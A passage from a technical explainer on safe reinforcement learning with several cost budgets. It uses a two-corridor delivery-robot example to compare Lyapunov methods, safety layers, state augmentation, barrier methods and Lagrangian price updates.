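| baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.075 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.0375 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0.019 | 4.25 |
| limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best policy that meets both budgets has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.5 and takes 2.5 minutes. To reach it from the limit in the last row, the robot would have to take the detour in corridor 2 half the time. This would add half a minute but leave room for 0.15 more collisions in corridor 1, enough to save 2 minutes there. But the update selects the fastest permitted action in each corridor separately, and in corridor 2 that is always the direct route.

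The energy budget doesn't affect this stall. It only requires the robot to go direct often enough, which every policy in the table does, so the numbers would be the same with the collision budget alone. A different joint baseline can also avoid the problem here, but not with the tighter collision budget.

### Sharing one budget's slack among the states

The table below compares the baseline above with one that chooses by coin toss in each corridor, under the same budgets, 0.65 and 4. It shows how long the robot takes once repeated updates bring no further improvement.

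| Division of the collision slack | From detour, then direct | From a coin toss in each corridor |
|---|---|---|
| all to corridor 1 | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| equal | 4 minutes | 3.25 minutes |
| all to corridor 2 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| in proportion to the time still to be saved | 4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

The first three rows are all solutions of Chow and colleagues' linear program. If the solver returns the third for the first baseline, the robot stays at 6 minutes and never uses its 0.15 collisions of slack.

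The last row shows one way to share slack according to need. At each state, the agent estimates how much time it could save by always taking the fastest action, then divides the slack in those proportions. Safe policy iteration already evaluates the task cost in every round, so the information for these estimates is available. From the coin-toss baseline, the agent could save 2 minutes in corridor 1 and half a minute in corridor 2, so corridor 1 gets four-fifths of the slack. From the other baseline, all the slack goes to corridor 1, and the robot reaches 4 minutes in one update. But no division of non-negative allowances gets the robot below 4 minutes from that baseline, because the robot never gives up the direct route in corridor 2.

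The cruder step-wise surrogate, which splits each budget equally among the steps and ignores the baseline, can do better when the baseline is poor. It allows the robot 0.325 expected collisions and 2 units of energy in each corridor, so both p₁ and p₂ must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The fastest such policy takes 3.25 minutes. The equal split works here because the robot, unlike the vehicle on the grid, takes only two steps, and their risks are similar.

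### A separate division for each cost

With several budgets, the state where slack matters most may differ from one budget to another. In the examples so far, the robot never gains by using more energy, so the division of the energy slack doesn't affect its speed. Suppose instead that the detour in corridor 2 lets the robot scan some shelves, which is worth 3 minutes of work. The detour there then counts as −1 minute and the direct route still counts as 1, so the robot's net time is 4 − 4p₁ + 2p₂.

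Suppose the budgets are 0.65 collisions and 5 units of energy, and the baseline policy goes direct with probability 0.5 in each corridor, for a net time of 3 minutes. This leaves slack of 0.15 collisions and 1 unit of energy. The robot would now do better by going direct more often in corridor 1, which uses collision slack, and less often in corridor 2, which uses energy slack.

| Collision slack | Energy slack | Permitted p₁ | Permitted p₂ | Best net minutes after one update |
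|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor 1 | corridor 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| corridor 1 | corridor 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| equal | equal | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.5 |
| corridor 2 | corridor 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| corridor 2 | corridor 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 |

The best division reaches the optimum in one update, and the worst allows no improvement. Chow and colleagues' linear program may put both slacks in the same corridor every time, which leaves the robot at 1 or 2 minutes. The equal division reaches the optimum at the second update, because its first policy leaves slack in both budgets. It is therefore a reasonable default when the designer doesn't know where each kind of slack is useful, although it wastes some slack on states where it isn't useful.

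### Looking back at the average harm so far

Satija and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids dividing the slack in advance. At each state, the average harm so far plus the expected harm still to come must stay within the whole budget. They estimate the harm so far with a backward value function, which reverses the usual recursion by adding the harm at a state to the expected estimate at the state before. They prove that the agent can learn this function from ordinary forward experience, provided that every policy keeps returning to all states and settles into stable visiting frequencies.

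Each state can therefore use all the slack, which is also the method's weakness. For example, the robot may have a coin-toss baseline and only the collision budget of 0.65. When it is in corridor 1, the baseline adds 0.25 expected collisions in corridor 2, so the robot may go direct every time, for a total of 0.65. When it is in corridor 2, the baseline has already added an average of 0.25 collisions in corridor 1, so the robot may go direct every time there too. Making both changes uses the same slack twice and raises the expected total to 0.8, which exceeds the budget.

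Satija and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of each update. Each of the robot's probabilities can change by at most 0.047, which keeps the next policy at 0.53 collisions or less. However, small updates don't remove the stall. From the detour-then-direct baseline, p₁ would rise slowly towards 0.5 while p₂ stayed at 1, and the robot would again end at 4 minutes.

Satija and colleagues compared this method with the Lyapunov approach on a 12-by-12 grid and three simulated control tasks. Their agents generally stayed within the budget more reliably but earned somewhat less reward on the grid. In one version of a task where the agent is rewarded for circling inside a safe region, some runs went over budget and could not recover. All agents started from random policies and relied on learned critics, so the comparison does not separate the effect of stricter conditions from that of estimation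 errors.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A backward value function averages over all the ways of reaching a state. The agent can instead track how much of its budget it has used in the current run and treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Its choice in corridor 2 can then depend on what it did in corridor 1.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) starts this record at the full budget and subtracts each safety cost as it occurs. With discounting, it also divides what remains by the discount factor at every step. Once the remaining budget is negative, it replaces the task cost with a large penalty. The result is an ordinary decision process without constraints, so Bellman's principle applies and almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it, with no baseline and no slack to divide.

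To apply this to the robot, we subtract each passage's collision risk, 0.4 or 0.1, from the risk budget and track both budgets, starting from 0.5 and 4. If the robot goes direct in corridor 1, it has 0.1 and 3 left, exactly enough for a detour. If it takes the detour first, it has 0.4 and 1 left, exactly enough for a direct passage. A planner compares the two complete routes and chooses the first, which takes 3 minutes. The Lyapunov method could not make this exchange from any other baseline.

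The stricter limit has to hold in every run, not only on average. With a collision budget of 0.65, the best policy that meets the budget on average takes 2.5 minutes by going direct twice in half of its runs. Those runs have a total risk of 0.8, so the stricter limit excludes them and the robot still takes 3 minutes. If the safety cost counted actual collisions, no policy could keep every run below 0.65, because even a detour can lead to a collision.

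To test what the extra state contributes, Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent balancing a double pendulum but kept the penalty. The agent left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at the task. Hiding the budget did less harm in a pendulum task where all runs started from similar positions, probably because the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by any given step in every run. Since the budget is the starting value of a state variable, Sootla and colleagues could also train one policy on random budgets between 5 and 100 and use it with budgets of 40 and 80.

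Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that the penalty is the same for small and large excesses, which gives the agent little guidance on how to improve. They also keep the accumulated cost in the state, but limit the expected amount by which a run exceeds its budget. In a simulated driving task with a budget of 25, their agent exceeded the budget in 9 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for a version that only had to meet it on average. The stricter limit reduced the return only slightly in this task, from 34.0 to 33.3.

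A more recent use is in language-model agents that work over many turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that see their remaining budget of steps, tokens or calls to outside software at every turn. Training penalises them according to the fraction of the budget they have used, so the limit discourages use but doesn't block any action.

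### Remaining budgets that hold on average

The remaining budget can also represent expected harm. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes a budget as input and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. McMahan's planner for average budgets works in a similar way. With budgets of 0.65 collisions and 4 units of energy, the robot could go direct in corridor 1 and leave 0.25 collisions and 3 units of energy for corridor 2. It can then toss a coin in corridor 2, which gives the optimal time of 2.5 minutes. The agent can therefore choose how to divide the budget with the task in mind.

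Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, replace this choice with a fixed rule. They first ignore the task and compute D_min(x), the least expected harm that any policy can cause from state x, and D_min(x, a), the same quantity when the agent starts with action a. An action is allowed if D_min(x, a) is at most the remaining budget b. The next budget is

b′ = D_min(x′) + ( b − D_min(x, a) ) / γ.

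The agent therefore always receives enough budget for the safest continuation, plus whatever it has not yet used. The budget rises after an unlucky move and falls after a lucky one, and the expected total cost still meets the original limit. Subtracting the actual cost instead would not work in a random environment, because an unlucky move could take the agent to a state where even the safest policy exceeds what is left.

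The rule can still exclude good policies, as Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge. Without discounting, a robot with a collision budget of 0.65 may go directly through corridor 1, because the safest continuation would bring its total to 0.5. It then has 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 left for corridor 2. A direct passage there would use 0.4, so the rule forbids the robot from choosing it, even with probability one half. The robot takes 3 minutes, half a minute more than necessary, but it avoids the stall at 4 minutes.

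This loss was small in Brahmanage and Kumar's grid experiment, where they could compute the optimal policy. Their method always met the budget, and the gap in reward disappeared as the agent's movements became less random. They also trained agents from fixed datasets on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups. Average costs in these groups were 57, 67 and 81 per cent of the limit, which suggests that the agents met their limits partly by leaving some of the budget unused.

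*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) handles tasks that never end by keeping a running total of the constraint violation. Steps under the limit lower the total and steps over it raise it, so the agent can exceed the limit for a while and make up for it later. The penalty for further violation grows with the total but never exceeds a fixed rate, whereas the theory of Sootla and colleagues uses an infinite penalty. This cap makes it possible to prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow no faster than about √T over T steps. The violation in this bound is again a signed total, so steps under the limit offset steps over it.

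### Several remaining budgets

With more than one budget in the state, an agent can reach a point where no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs by tracking a remaining budget for each and allowing only actions that pass every test. They prove that some action always passes when there is one cost. They don't prove this for several costs, and the robot example shows that it isn't always true.

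Suppose the budgets are 0.6 collisions and 3.5 units of energy, which the robot can meet by randomising. The rule forbids a detour in corridor 1, because even the lowest-energy continuation would bring the total to 4 units. The robot may go direct, which leaves it 0.2 collisions and 2.5 units of energy. In corridor 2, going direct would add 0.4 collisions and a detour would use 3 units of energy, so both are forbidden. The robot reached this dead end because the collision limit in corridor 1 was checked as if it would take the detour next, while the energy limit was checked as if it would go direct. The same conflict arises when Lyapunov functions for different costs come from different baselines.

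The problem goes away if the agent can always take an action that uses no resources. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) also tracks a list of remaining budgets and blocks any action that would exceed one of them. It assumes that doing nothing is always possible and uses no resources, so at least one action always remains. This assumption suits interventions such as doses or repairs, but not the robot, which has to get through each corridor and uses up both budgets whichever way it goes. The method also treats collisions separately from resources, because collisions depend on future chance events as well as on the action.

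The other drawback is a larger state space. Sootla and colleagues did not study problems with several constraints, but they warn that each constraint adds a dimension that the policy and its critics must cover. If a planner for the vehicle's grid of 625 cells rounds each remaining budget to 100 levels, it has 62,500 states with one budget, 6.25 million with two and 625 million with three. The Lyapunov method keeps the original 625 states however many budgets there are.

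## How are several limits enforced on a neural-network policy?

An agent with only a few possible actions can apply the Lyapunov conditions by solving a small linear program at each state. A robot that sets its own speed and steering has infinitely many actions and almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its policy is usually a neural network, and changing any of the network's parameters θ can alter its behaviour in any state. In 2019, Chow and colleagues proposed two ways to apply the conditions to such policies. One restricts how the parameters change at each update, and the other corrects each action before the robot takes it. Both extend to several safety costs, but correcting actions then takes more computation, and errors in the critics can leave no action that satisfies every limit.

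### Limiting the change in parameters

Let the current network, with parameters θ_B, be the baseline. For each safety cost i, a critic estimates Qᵢ(x, a), the expected total of that cost if the agent takes action a in state x and then follows the baseline. After a small change in the parameters, the expected value of Qᵢ at x changes by about (θ − θ_B) · Gᵢ(x), where the gradient Gᵢ(x) measures how sensitive this value is to each parameter. The Lyapunov condition then becomes a linear limit on the parameters:

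(θ − θ_B) · Gᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for every state x and every cost i.

With a continuous range of states, there are infinitely many of these limits. An algorithm could enforce only the tightest one for each cost, but Chow and colleagues warn that taking a maximum over states can make training unstable. They instead average both sides over states sampled from the baseline's runs. With the constant allowance εᵢ = (1 − γ)(dᵢ₀ − Dᵢ(π_B)), the averaged limit is

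Dᵢ(π_B) + (θ − θ_B) · (average of Gᵢ) / (1 − γ) ≤ dᵢ₀.

The left side is a linear prediction of the new policy's total cost, so each budget adds only one inequality. Chow and colleagues note that constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method, uses the same constraint.

Averaging across states lets less harm at one state offset more at another, so it can remove the stall caused by separate limits at each state. With budgets of 0.65 collisions and 4 units of energy, the delivery robot that takes the detour and then goes direct could switch in one update to the fastest acceptable policy, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.5. The prediction is exact here because the robot passes through both corridors whatever it does.

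A limit averaged over the baseline's states can be badly wrong when a new policy visits different states. Suppose the baseline enters a storeroom in one run out of a hundred and drives slowly there, without collisions. Driving fast in the storeroom would cause one expected collision, and the budget has 0.15 to spare. Entering more often adds nothing to the estimated collisions, because the baseline drives slowly inside, and driving fast adds only 0.01 per run, because the baseline is rarely there. The averaged limit therefore permits a policy that always enters and always drives fast, which actually adds one expected collision per run.

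Separate limits prevent this. An allowance of 1 in the storeroom lets the robot drive fast there and uses 0.01 of the slack, leaving 0.14 for the starting state. But because the storeroom's limit is 1, each additional entry counts as a full collision at the start. The robot can therefore enter in at most 15 per cent of runs, the rate that exactly meets the budget.

Small updates reduce the problem. If the probabilities of entering and of driving fast each rise by 0.01, the predicted increase is 0.0001 collisions and the true increase is 0.0002. This gap shrinks with the square of the step size. Chow and colleagues keep updates small by penalising large differences between the old and new policies. Even so, meeting an averaged limit no longer guarantees that each new policy is safe.

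### Correcting each action

The other method adds a safety layer to the end of the network. The network proposes an action π_θ(x), and the layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the Lyapunov condition at the current state. With one cost, it solves

minimise ½ ‖a − π_θ(x)‖² subject to g(x) · (a − π_B(x)) ≤ ε,

where g(x) is the gradient of the safety critic with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action. The allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the proposed action is on the wrong side, the layer moves it straight back to the boundary:

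a* = π_θ(x) − λ g(x), with λ = max{ 0, ( g(x) · (π_θ(x) − π_B(x)) − ε ) / ( g(x) · g(x) ) }.

The 2019 preprint has a plus sign before λ where there should be a minus sign. Suppose the baseline speed is 0, the proposed speed is 2, g is 1 and ε is 0.5. Then λ is 1.5. Subtracting it gives 0.5, the highest permitted speed, whereas adding it gives 3.5. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the published version, has the minus sign. It also lets the layer project a mixture of the proposed and baseline actions, which keeps the policy closer to the baseline.

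The correction is a simple formula, so ordinary training can adjust the network through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the same approach, turning a learned safety critic into one linear limit and solving the projection with a formula.

The safety layer requires the baseline's action, and the baseline is the previous network with its own safety layer. The agent would therefore have to store every earlier policy, as Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) point out in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*. Policy distillation, which safe DQN also uses, avoids this by training a network to copy the policy, but they found that copying errors led to frequent constraint violations.

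### When two limits apply at once

With m costs, the layer must find the nearest action that satisfies m linear limits. Chow and colleagues say that their formula extends to this case if at most one limit is active, meaning the corrected action lies exactly on it. They take this condition from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the safety layer for limits on the next state, such as a maximum temperature in a data centre. The rule in that paper calculates λ for each limit separately, then corrects the action only for the limit with the largest λ.

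Suppose the network outputs the action (2, 2), and the limits are a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 and a₁ ≤ 0.5. The table shows what each kind of correction does.

| Correction | Result | a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 | a₁ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only for the sum (λ = 1) | (1, 1) | met | broken |
| only for a₁ (λ = 1.5) | (0.5, 2) | broken | met |
| for a₁, then for the sum | (0.25, 1.75) | met | met |
| for both together | (0.5, 1.5) | met | met |

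The rule picks the correction for a₁, which leaves the sum at 2.5. Applying the two corrections in turn satisfies both limits here but changes the action more than necessary. The nearest acceptable action is (0.5, 1.5), where both limits are active. When the gradients point in opposing directions, as they do for the robot's collisions and energy, the later correction can violate the limit that the earlier one satisfied.

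Choosing the largest λ can also fail when only one limit is active at the solution, because λ depends on the units of each limit. If the limit on a₁ is relaxed to 1.5 and written as 0.1a₁ ≤ 0.15, its λ is 5. The rule then returns (1.5, 2), which breaks the limit on the sum. The correct answer is (1, 1), where only the limit on the sum is active. The proof by Dalal and colleagues misses the case where the proposed action breaks a limit that is inactive at the correct solution. Dividing each limit by the length of its gradient fixes this, because λ then equals the distance from the proposed action to the limit.

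Dalal and colleagues suggest three remedies for several active limits. One is to include a quadratic-program solver in the network, which finds the exact projection but has to run an iterative calculation for every action. Another is to try each combination of limits that might be active. For the pair above, requiring the corrected action to lie on both limits gives

2λ₁ + λ₂ = 2 and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.5,

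so λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Both are positive, which confirms that this combination is the right one. If the action has n components, no more than n limits need a positive λ, however many budgets there are. For a robot with a speed and a turning rate, it is therefore enough to try single limits and pairs. With 10 budgets and a robot with eight joints, there could be 1,013 combinations to check.

Their third remedy is to learn one model for several limits, for example by treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single quantity. In a small test with two walls, this worked about as well as separate models. Dalal and colleagues caution that combining more than a few limits in one model needs more study.

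A more recent form of this remedy comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*. They assume a known model of how the machine moves, and let hᵢ(x) be the room left before limit i. They combine I limits into

h(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ hᵢ(x)),

a smooth version of the smallest hᵢ. The combined value is never above the smallest hᵢ and is at most ln(I)/κ below it. With two limits and κ = 10, the method therefore gives up at most 0.07 of the available room. There is only one limit left to enforce, so the projection again has a simple formula, which made training considerably cheaper than running a solver.

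Limits can still conflict after they are combined. The gradient of h is a weighted average of the separate gradients, so opposing gradients can cancel out. The formula then leaves the proposed action unchanged. For their safety guarantee, Wang and colleagues assume that no correction is needed whenever this happens.

Dalal and colleagues tested their rule with several limits. In one of their four simulated tasks, a ball had to follow a target inside a cube with six walls. The safety layer allowed no violations in any of the four tasks, over 10 random seeds each, and corners caused no problems. But these limits are easy to satisfy together, because moving away from one wall doesn't force the ball into another, and a margin in front of each wall left time for corrections.

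### When no action satisfies every limit

For several costs, the linear limits on an action are

gᵢ(x) · (a − π_B(x)) ≤ εᵢ for every i.

The baseline's own action makes the left side of every constraint zero, so it satisfies them all as long as no estimated slack is negative, whatever the gradients are. If no action satisfies every constraint, at least one slack must be negative, which means the critics estimate that the baseline exceeds at least one of its budgets. A single negative slack may still leave some actions available, but it rules out all of them when another constraint blocks the necessary correction or the robot can't change its action enough.

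For example, let x be the change in the probability that the delivery robot goes direct in one corridor. Suppose that the estimated allowances there are −0.03 collisions and 0.1 units of energy:

0.3x ≤ −0.03 and −2x ≤ 0.1.

The collision limit requires x ≤ −0.1 and the energy limit requires x ≥ −0.05, so no change satisfies both.

Both budgets can be met even when the limits above are incompatible. Under budgets of 0.65 and 4, a robot that makes 1.05 direct passages on average meets both, with 0.515 expected collisions and 3.9 units of energy used. Its true slacks are 0.135 and 0.1. If the collision critic overestimates total collisions by 0.165, the estimated collision slack is −0.03. Assigning all of each slack to one corridor then gives the two incompatible limits.

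Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, measured how often a safety layer has no solution, meaning that no action satisfies every limit. Three simulated agents had to reach their targets without colliding, which gave six limits, and a quadratic-program solver corrected their actions together. There were no collisions under normal conditions. In two harder settings, the researchers linked 20.9 per cent of episodes to the lack of a solution when the agents started in unsafe positions, and 56.7 per cent when the agents received random pushes.

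The solution was to let the solver exceed any limit, with a penalty for doing so. It minimises the change in the action plus a large weight times the total excess. Compared with having no safety layer, these soft limits reduced collisions during training by about 98 per cent, both after unsafe starts and with random pushes. Strict limits reduced them by 84 per cent after unsafe starts and by 42 per cent with random pushes. The soft limits had little effect on rewards when the agents were pushed, but after unsafe starts the average reward was −136, compared with −84 under strict limits.

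Making the limits soft need not change the solution when they are compatible. In the example with the proposed action (2, 2), the values of λ at the solution are 0.5 and 1, so any penalty weight above 1 on each limit still gives (0.5, 1.5). *ElastiQP* (2026) uses the same property in a solver for robots, and conflicts between inequality limits never cause that solver to fail.

When the limits conflict, the weights determine which one the solver exceeds. With large and equal weights in the corridor example, the solver chooses x = −0.05, which respects the energy limit and exceeds the collision limit by 0.015. If the designer measures energy in tens of units, the energy limit becomes −0.2x ≤ 0.01, and the same weights give x = −0.1, which respects the collision limit instead. Equal weights therefore treat the budgets equally only if their units are comparable.

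### Critic errors and safety factors

An overestimated cost can block every action, but an underestimated cost is more dangerous. It makes the budget appear to have slack that doesn't exist, so the safety layer lets the agent exceed the budget without any sign of trouble. Jeddi and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident on data unlike their training data, and a changing policy keeps producing such data. Each extra budget adds another critic that may be wrong. If each of three critics independently made a dangerous error at 10 per cent of states, at least one would do so at about 27 per cent of states.

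The allowances are also small compared with the totals that the critics estimate. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 5, the constant allowance is 0.05. If the expected total cost is 20, an error of 1 per cent is 0.2, which is four times that allowance. Only errors in the differences between actions affect the Lyapunov condition, because an error that is the same for every action cancels out.

The linear approximation causes an error even if the critic is perfect. Suppose collision harm is 0.1 times the square of the speed, the baseline speed is 1, and harm may increase by at most 0.1. The gradient at the baseline is 0.2, so the layer permits speeds up to 1.5. At that speed, harm actually increases by 0.125, which is 25% more than allowed.

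Accurate predictions on a test set don't guarantee that a safety layer will work well either. Dalal and colleagues collected some of their training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode. Their model of the safety limits predicted this data more accurately than data with a new random action at every step, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. The model learned more about how actions affect safety from the more varied data.

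In their published paper, Chow and colleagues state that their algorithms don't account for these errors explicitly and so have "no provable safety guarantee". They suggest an extra update that reduces the safety cost whenever the policy goes over budget. In the preprint, they also suggest a safety factor δ, which replaces the budget d₀ with d₀(1 − δ) during training. The policy then stays within the true budget if the total error is no larger than δd₀.

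When there are several budgets, tightening them with safety factors can leave no policy that meets them all. The table shows the same factor applied to the robot's budgets of 0.65 and 4.

| Cut to both budgets | Collision budget | Energy budget | Values of q that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 3.6 | 1.2 to 1.28 |
| 12% | 0.572 | 3.52 | 1.24 |
| 15% | 0.5525 | 3.4 | none |

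The 10 per cent cut raises the shortest expected time from 2.5 to 2.72 minutes. If both budgets are cut by more than 12 per cent, no policy meets them. If each budget applied alone, the designer could cut the collision budget by 69 per cent or the energy budget by 50 per cent. When both apply, reducing them by the same factor can cover an error of at most 0.078 collisions.

The factors can differ. If energy use is easy to measure but collision risk is not, the designer could leave the energy budget unchanged and cut the collision budget by up to 23 per cent. A designer should base each factor on the expected error for that cost, then check that some policy still meets all the reduced budgets.

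### Tests of the two projection methods

Chow and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, each with one safety cost and 10 random seeds. In one, a two-legged running robot could exceed a speed limit in at most 50 of its 200 steps. In another, a point-shaped agent had to run in a circle while staying mostly within a narrow safe region. In the other two, a point-shaped agent and a four-legged robot each collected objects while limiting the number of bombs they touched.

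The researchers added the projections to two standard learning algorithms, DDPG, which can reuse data from earlier policies, and PPO, which learns from the current policy's data. The Lyapunov agents soon brought their costs below the limit and kept them there, while the costs of agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty tended to fluctuate around it. Correcting the agent's actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than limiting how much its parameters changed. With DDPG, the penalty method did better at the circling task but violated the constraint more often.

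These results don't show how much of the safety comes from the projections. Chow and colleagues searched extensively for the best settings for each method, including whether to use the extra safety update, and reported the best ones. Their version of CPO was also identical to their own parameter projection with PPO, and it lacked the original CPO's check that shortens overly large steps.

In a harder navigation task, a simulated robot with noisy sensors had to reach a goal outside its view while keeping the total impact energy of its collisions under a limit. The Lyapunov agents reached the goal within the limit more often than the others, but every method's average impact energy ended above it. Chow and colleagues attribute this to critic errors and randomness, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. They also ran one trained policy on a real 150-kilogram robot, which travelled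 about 500 metres through an office and avoided people and other obstacles.

### A barrier instead of a projection

Sikchi and colleagues replace the projection with a barrier that discourages the policy from approaching its limits. They state their method, Lyapunov barrier policy optimization (LBPO), for m costs. Each cost adds this term to the task objective, which the agent minimises:

−β log( εᵢ − [ Qᵢ(x, π(x)) − Qᵢ(x, π_B(x)) ] ).

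The expression inside the logarithm is the part of the allowance that the new action leaves unused. As it approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. A larger β makes the agent more cautious.

In practice, LBPO uses the gradient of this term at the baseline, where it equals β/εᵢ times the gradient of the safety critic. Each cost therefore has a penalty weight of β/εᵢ, which rises as its allowance εᵢ shrinks. With β = 0.005, a cost with an allowance of 0.05 has a weight of 0.1, and one with an allowance of 0.005 has a weight of 1. LBPO then shortens the step until the estimated Lyapunov conditions hold and the new policy is close enough to the old one.

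When there are several costs, this weighting has the advantage that changing a cost's units doesn't change its influence on the update, because its gradient and its allowance change by the same factor. For the robot with budgets of 0.65 and 4, the collision barrier pushes the policy towards fewer direct passages and the energy barrier pushes it towards more. Their effects cancel at q = 1.25, the midpoint between the two limits.

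However, the barrier requires every slack to be strictly positive. If even one budget is exhausted, its weight becomes infinite, even if the proposed change would reduce that cost. Under budgets of 0.5 and 4, every acceptable policy of the robot uses up both budgets, so LBPO can't start. A projection could at least keep the baseline's action.

Sikchi and colleagues compared LBPO with other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. Obstacles counted toward a single safety cost with a budget of 25, so the experiments didn't test several barriers together. All the constrained methods earned almost no reward on the four tasks with a four-legged robot. The table averages their results over the other eight tasks and gives rewards relative to an unconstrained agent.

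| Method | Policies over budget during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Lyapunov action projection | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery only | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

The recovery-only agent maximises reward while its latest policy is within budget, and otherwise minimises the safety cost. Sikchi and colleagues argue that this simple rule explains most of the safety of CPO and the Lyapunov projection, because both also use recovery steps. The figures only partly support this, since the projection was over budget less often than the recovery-only agent on six of the eight tasks. Sikchi and colleagues also wrote their own version of the projection because the original code was not available, so the projection's results may reflect their implementation.

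LBPO's advantage may come from its tolerance of critic errors. In a small additional test, an agent earned reward for moving away from its starting point but incurred an equal safety cost. As Sikchi and colleagues gave the critic less data, violations rose quickly for CPO and the action projection, but much less for LBPO. The barrier keeps the policy some distance from the limit, whereas a projected action often lies exactly on it, so even a small underestimate of the cost can put the policy over budget.

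## How do other methods handle several constraints, and how do they fail?

Most constrained learning methods use a policy's expected total for each cost instead of setting limits at individual states. They differ in how they use those totals to change the policy. They can therefore avoid the stall that separate limits cause, but most let the agent exceed a budget during training.

### One price for each cost

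Multiplier methods, also called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, turn each budget into a price. Safety cost i gets a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the agent minimises

C(π) + Σ λᵢ ( Dᵢ(π) − dᵢ₀ ).

With fixed prices this is an ordinary learning problem in which each step costs c + Σ λᵢdᵢ. After each round, the method changes every price in proportion to the overspend on that cost:

λᵢ ← max{ 0, λᵢ + η ( Dᵢ(π) − dᵢ₀ ) },

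where η is the step size. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, a high final price means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce that cost.

For any nonnegative Lagrange multipliers, the minimum of the Lagrangian over all policies is a lower bound on the best task cost achievable within the budgets, because a policy that meets every budget makes every constraint term zero or negative. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the highest of these lower bounds equals the best task cost, for any number of constraints, if some policy stays strictly under every budget. This is called strong duality, and the proof relies on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

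For the delivery robot with budgets of 0.65 collisions and 4 units of energy, the correct penalties are 3.33 minutes per collision and zero for energy. Going direct in corridor 2 saves 1 minute but adds 0.3 collisions, which carry a penalty of 1 minute. Two direct passages take 2 minutes and exceed the collision budget by 0.15, so their total with the penalty is 2 + 3.33 × 0.15 = 2.5 minutes. This equals the shortest expected time possible within both budgets.

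Neural networks can represent most policies only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap in value is at most

( B₀ + B Σ λᵢ ) ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the approximation error, B₀ and B are the largest task and safety signals of a single step, and the λᵢ are the correct prices for slightly tightened budgets. The prices add up, so the bound gets worse when several budgets are expensive to meet. Their experiment had one constraint: an agent on a grid had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap vanished when they solved each priced problem exactly, and it shrank more slowly when they took one policy-gradient step per price change.

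Strict feasibility keeps the correct multipliers bounded. With budgets of 0.5 and 4, which the robot can only just meet, multipliers of λ₁ = 5 minutes per collision and λ₂ = 0 minutes per unit of energy lead to the best policy, but so do 1,005 and 150. When no policy meets the budgets, the multipliers grow without bound. By the impossibility certificate for budgets of 0.4 and 4, 20 times any policy's collision excess plus 3 times its energy excess equals 2. With η = 1, 20λ₁ + 3λ₂ therefore rises by at least 2 at every update, whatever the robot does.

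### Oscillation and the scale of each cost

Even when all the budgets can be met, the policies may never converge. Suppose the robot starts with both Lagrange multipliers at zero, uses η = 1 and finds the best policy for each set of multipliers. With budgets of 0.65 and 4, its first 23 policies all take the direct route twice, with 0.8 expected collisions, while the collision multiplier rises to 3.45. The robot then takes the detour in corridor 2, which lowers its expected collisions to 0.5 and the multiplier to 3.3. At 3.3 it goes back to taking the direct route twice, and it alternates between these two policies from then on.

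On average, the alternating robot has 0.65 collisions and takes 2.5 minutes, which is optimal. But every second policy exceeds the collision budget, and whenever training stops, the operator is left with one of the two wrong policies. A smaller η makes the Lagrange multiplier swing less, but the policy still jumps whenever the multiplier crosses 3.33. A smaller η also lengthens the initial period over budget.

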